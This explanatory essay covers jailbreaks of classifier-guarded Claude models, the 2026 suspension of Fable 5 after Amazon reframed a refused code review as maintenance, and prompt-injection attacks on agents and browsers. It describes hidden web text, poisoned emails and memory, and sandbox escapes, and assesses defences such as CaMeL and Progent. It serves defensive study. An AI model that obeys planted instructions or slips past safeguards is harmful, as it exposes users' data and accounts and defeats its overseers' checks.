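In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the system adds about 1% more computation. Attackers spent some 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a strategy that got the model to answer at least six of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No strategy worked on all eight, so Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the paper also defines a universal jailbreak as one that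 works on a majority of questions, and the high-risk vulnerability appears to meet that definition.

At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk finds, so the improvement in robustness could be partly luck. The reductions in cost and refusals are much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version with two stages but no probe.

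### Worse answers from a jailbroken model

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may still get a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of doctoral-level science with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. The first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and an attacker who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would gain little from the remaining advantage.

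However, the second jailbreak removed only about half of that advantage, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that impair the model less. The impairment will also matter less as models improve, because a strong but impaired model could still give more knowledgeable answers than an unimpaired older one.

### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly attacks new models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI found jailbreaks for every leading model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies attributes to developers' investment in safeguards. A model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, consistent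 with what Dziemian and colleagues found for prompt injection.

Automation can greatly reduce an attacker's work. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, presented an automated attack that evaded the strongest safeguards in commercial use, classifiers of a kind that had survived thousands of hours of human attack. The hours people spend attacking a safeguard in a bug bounty are therefore a poor guide to how long it would withstand an automated attack.

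In June 2026, Anthropic extended the two-stage design to cybersecurity, a harder problem because people who defend software and people who attack it ask many of the same questions. By contrast, almost nobody has a good reason to ask for a nerve agent recipe. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

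In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. This goal fits the cost standard. Before the launch, a public bounty on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts. Two jailbreaks succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks, and neither was universal. Participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own attacking agent could do both. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

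AISI had more success. Its testers took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole long task. Another outside team, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt a jailbreak that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. It then spent about five days on the boundary-point method without finding a universal jailbreak.

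### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026. Within days, a hobbyist who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) took the claim as proof that the restriction had failed. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the classifiers, that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, public information. If so, Pliny got past one layer of the defence and obtained nothing dangerous. Either way, a few screenshots cannot establish that a method works across most forbidden questions.

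A separate finding by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had far greater consequences. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary on June 11 to warn that the new models could be jailbroken. The next day, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

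Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding "narrow" and said the flaws it had exposed were minor and already known. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Kahn's *Fix this code* (2026), she wrote that Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security flaws but had repaired it when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. The model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, and an attacker might also want to find them. Moussouris denied that this was a "guardrail bypass" and called it the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

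Officials objected both to the jailbreak and to how Anthropic had handled it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) called the company "overly confident", and an official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* accused it of recklessness. People close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything, and that on the first call it was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no details of the threat.

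The two sides also disagreed about what Amazon had unlocked. Fox Business reported that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it found that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This test and Moussouris's review both come from Anthropic's side, and Amazon declined to discuss its findings. Still, if a much weaker model can write the same code, that code is poor evidence that the workaround unlocked Mythos 5's special abilities.

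Whether Amazon's technique was a jailbreak depends partly on how Anthropic draws its boundaries. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls these requests a safety margin. The technique got Fable 5 to help with requests in this margin, which its safeguards were supposed to block. That makes it a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but Moussouris is right that the help itself was routine.

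The officials' concern was reasonable, because a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more harm. One official told Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had acknowledged this at launch. It replied that no developer can currently offer perfect resistance, so a rule against releasing any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. To justify a withdrawal under the cost or damage standard, the government would have had to show that Amazon's technique gave attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

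### Patching after each discovery

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic was using rapid response, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024. In this approach, a developer accepts that some jailbreaks will succeed, watches for them, and trains its safeguards to block each new one. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose.

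Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, based on a static test of that one known technique. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. These extra false alarms partly support Moussouris's earlier warning that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders.

The repair took about two and a half weeks, roughly as the security experts in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) had predicted. They also warned that new bypasses might follow. Fable 5 was offline during the repair, so nobody could use the technique on it. A developer that kept its model running would have to either leave users exposed until the patch arrived or block requests more broadly. Rapid response also works only if the developer learns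 of the jailbreak, which a criminal has good reason to keep secret.

Anthropic later eased some of the restrictions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that an update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, states that the new model lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic therefore permitted much of what Amazon's technique had obtained.

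### A single answer and a universal jailbreak

Hobbyists often say that people jailbreak every new model within hours or days. The evidence largely supports them if getting one answer the model should have refused counts as a jailbreak. AISI needed only a few hours to jailbreak Fable 5. But Anthropic stated on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it, and in September that it had found no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5.1.

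Fewer ready-made jailbreaks also work on newer models. 0DIN, a security firm that catalogues them, counted 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, including almost all that disguised the request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. A jailbreak copied from the internet will therefore usually fail against these models, but a skilled and patient attacker has a better chance.

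Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to help governments and developers tell minor jailbreaks from serious ones. It scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would probably have received that rating.

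The scale would have made the argument in June more precise. But under it, the same dangerous answer counts as less and less severe as other companies release more capable models. Each developer could then excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to its competitors' models, even as the total danger grows.

### Models that anyone can download

Almost none of these safeguards work once a developer publishes a model's weights. A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer cannot see the conversations, close an account, patch the copy or withdraw it. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models can apply rapid response only in the next release.

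One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on hazardous biology from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, far more than models given safeguards after the main training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use hazardous information in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection once a model can search the web. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to repair a software flaw includes much of what is needed to find one.

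## Prompt injection in deployed agents, and defence by system design

A jailbreak usually gives the attacker only text, but a prompt injection can let them use someone else's email account or computer. Researchers have shown this in many commercial products. In 2025 they found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the flaw let an attacker steal data without the user doing anything.

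Johann Rehberger, who later attacked Claude Code's auto mode, published a series of similar findings in August 2025. One showed that Google's programming agent, Jules, could obey instructions invisible to a human reader. Willison noted in *The Summer of Johann* that every attack in the series began when a model read untrusted content, such as a web page or a bug report. Rehberger was still finding new attacks a year later. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists one in which data leaked through the Mac's Terminal program instead of the agent's reply, so controls on the reply could not stop the leak.

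In July 2026, four teams published research on AI agent security within about ten days. According to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026), all four had found the same flaw, but only one finding was clearly a prompt injection. In that study, researchers sent emails to an inbox connected to an agent that keeps notes about its user. More than half the time, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory, where they could affect later conversations, without warning the user.

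The other three teams found different weaknesses. Manifold Security showed that a malicious browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension forged a click, and the assistant's software treated it as the user's own. The flaw was still unfixed in July. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the user had to approve the forged task unless they had switched approvals off. Semgrep spent less than £75 retraining an open-weight model to write insecure code. PromptArmor found constant changes in what the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack can do. Complete resistance to planted instructions in the model would have stopped the email attack, but not the forged click or the retrained model.

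Programming agents are especially exposed because they can run code. Adversa AI's digest for the same month lists a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, that let a web page start the attacker's software with the developer's privileges. Amazon has fixed it. The digest also lists two flaws in Cursor, a competitor, that attackers could exploit without a click from the user and that had severity scores of 9.8 out of 10.

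### Demonstrations and real attacks

All of these findings came from researchers rather than victims, but there is also evidence that attackers are trying prompt injection. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks. The planted instructions show that attackers have tried, but not that any agent sent them money or data.

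We can't tell from such reports how often prompt injection succeeds in practice. Researchers choose which products to attack and mostly publish their successes, and companies that sell protection have a reason to publicise threats. Some successful attacks may also go unreported, because a user whose assistant quietly forwards a file may never find out. To estimate a success rate, we would need to know how many planted instructions agents read and how many they obeyed. Developers are in the best position to count these. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that most of the known attempts to steal information through ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but this leaves out any attacks OpenAI didn't notice.

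### The dispute over browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. In 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. OpenAI launched an AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that October, and researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google document could change what its agent did. Fortune (2025) reports that Brave also published research warning that all AI browsers are vulnerable to prompt injection.

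Brave has a commercial interest here, but later tests partly support it. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into bypassing their guardrails. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a test in which four of seven browsers were vulnerable to attacks that make the agent hand over personal data. The other three may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

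OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025) likewise called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. The company had trained an attacking model, much like the later GPT-Red, to find injections that worked on Atlas. One was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then retrained the agent on such attacks. It hoped to find new ones before criminals did and to keep raising the cost of attacks, so it was aiming to meet the cost standard.

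The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading and argues that it shifts responsibility onto users. Scams exploit human inattention and trust, and users can learn to spot them. Prompt injection exploits the model's inability to reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's, a technical flaw that only the developer can repair. OpenAI's post did give users some responsibility, advising them to stay logged out where possible, check what they approve, and avoid broad requests.

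The Decoder also reported that targeted attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 more than three times in ten, and called this unacceptable for an agent that handles money. This appears to be the success rate after ten tries. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for programming tasks as 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

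In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the most effective real injections now resemble the tricks people play on office staff, and that filters usually miss them because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie. One such email, from 2025, worked half the time in tests on ChatGPT. OpenAI recommends treating an agent like a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it uses software to cap refunds. Developers should likewise limit what a deceived agent can do "even if some attacks succeed".

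This largely answers The Decoder's objection, because building such limits is the developer's job. But the comparison understates one danger, since an injection that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, while a story that fools one employee may not fool the next.

OpenAI still combines training with limits outside the model. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and go through a separate check before they act. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% for resisting injections in outside content, which means that about one in 35 of those injections got through.

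### Taking away one of three abilities

Willison's best-known design rule is to avoid giving an agent all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. For example, an assistant that reads confidential files and strangers' emails can't leak the files if it has no way to send anything out.

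The rule covers only theft, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges. An agent that cannot communicate might still delete a company's records. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers this case too. It states that in any one session an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
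- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must have some other reliable way to check its actions.

Willison liked the rule but objected to a diagram in which Meta labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things might do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without it could make changes only where they do no serious harm, such as in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

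Ayzenberg's answer works only if the developer judges correctly which systems matter. Adversa AI lists research on seven sandbox escapes by programming agents. The agents rarely broke out directly, and more often wrote a file inside the sandbox that trusted software outside later ran.

The exception for human supervision is also weak, since people approve dangerous actions too. When Atlas launched, OpenAI described a "watch mode" that would pause the agent if the user looked away from a sensitive site. Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent kept running both times. He thinks it is unfair to leave such security decisions to ordinary users.

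ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts the third part of the trifecta, outside communication. OpenAI introduced it as an optional setting for people at higher risk, and it became available on personal accounts in June 2026. Willison (2026) approved of the design and quoted OpenAI's warning that injections can still reach the model and distort its answers. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode and accessed a user's entire chat history. OpenAI patched the flaw. Limits enforced by ordinary software can also fail, but engineers can usually find and fix the exact fault, which they can't do with a model's tendency to obey planted text.

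### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

An assistant that can't send email is safe but not very useful. CaMeL, a system Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text and still send messages. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the budget file to Priya, whose address is in the meeting notes. An attacker has edited the notes, replacing Priya's address with their own and adding an instruction to send the payroll file as well.

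The first model receives only the user's request and uses it to write a short program: open the notes, find Priya's address, open the budget file, and send the file to that address. Since this model never reads the notes, the attacker's instruction can't add a step to the program, and the payroll file isn't sent.

A second model reads the notes and returns an address. It has no tools, so an attacker who controls it can only make it return the wrong address.

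Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a label to every value. The address's label shows that it came from the notes, and the budget file's label lists the people allowed to read it. Before sending anything, the software checks these labels against a rule, such as requiring that the recipient either come from the user's request or already have permission to read the file. Clever wording doesn't affect this check, because it uses only the labels. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the software blocks the email or asks the user.

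CaMeL is also less convenient than an unprotected agent. In this example, Priya's real address would fail the same check if she did not yet have permission to read the budget. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, the set of simulated environments, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. Of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop, none succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and a developer must rebuild an existing agent to adopt it.

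CaMeL does not ensure that what the user reads is true. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, the attacker can make the second model write a false one, and the software will not block it because it involves no forbidden action. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program opens a certain web page only when a private figure is above some limit, the page's owner can learn something about the figure from whether the visit happens. CaMeL's designers demonstrated leaks of this general kind themselves. The labels can also be wrong from the start, because the system treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text that an attacker has tricked the user into pasting.

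### Adaptive attacks on system-level defences

Most of the evidence for such defences comes from static tests, and the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in static tests. Narisetty and colleagues therefore consider confidence in defence by system design premature. However, an attacker does face a harder task here, because they must both fool the model and find a harmful action that the rules allow.

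*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an attack that needs few tries and no inside knowledge. Like one of the searches by Nasr and colleagues, the attack uses a language model to improve on the most successful injections so far. The attacking model has to guess the type of defence and isn't given the user's exact request.

Five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack sometimes got through four of them, but not the fifth, Progent. Against PIGuard, the detector that had done best in the study by Nasr and colleagues, the attack success rate rose from zero to 28.0%.

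Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and what values it may pass to them. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can update them, so an attacker could try to manipulate that model. Progent's designers had tested such attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues repeated and extended the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as the agent. In their test, Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack written by hand did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

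Both results are encouraging, but neither attack was as strong as those of Nasr and colleagues or the DeepMind agent swarm. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template on a weak model and did not try a gradient-optimised attack. The 4.2% also matters because, even when Progent's software enforces a rule every time, an attack will still succeed if the rule permits what the attacker wants.

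### Why general assistants are hard to confine

System-level defences can offer guarantees, but narrow ones. Software that enforces rules on an agent's actions will, if it works correctly, block any action the rules forbid, whatever the model has read. OpenAI says one of its safeguards aims to guarantee that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web addresses it opens, but not that the pages are trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

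Such rules are easiest to write when the user's request is precise. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, requests that name an action but leave its details to a document, and requests to do whatever the document requires. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, software can at least block every action except a payment. But when the user asks the agent to deal with an email, the attacker's request may look like part of the job, and a rule strict enough to block it would probably block legitimate requests too.

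OpenAI's advice to avoid broad requests is therefore sound, but much of an assistant's value comes from handling them. Ma and colleagues point out that people usually delegate the details. Their results also show a trade-off between security and usefulness, since most of the ten defences either let attacks through or made the agent considerably worse at its ordinary work.

The list of things to forbid also keeps growing. Connectors typically give an assistant all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and of the 2,517 connectors that PromptArmor tracked, 931 changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could destroy data rose from zero to four, so a limit that was adequate when a user approved the connector might not be a month later. A company can cap its refund agent's payouts because it knows in advance what the agent is for, but the owner of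 a general assistant often doesn't know what it will need to do until an email arrives, and that email may come from an attacker.
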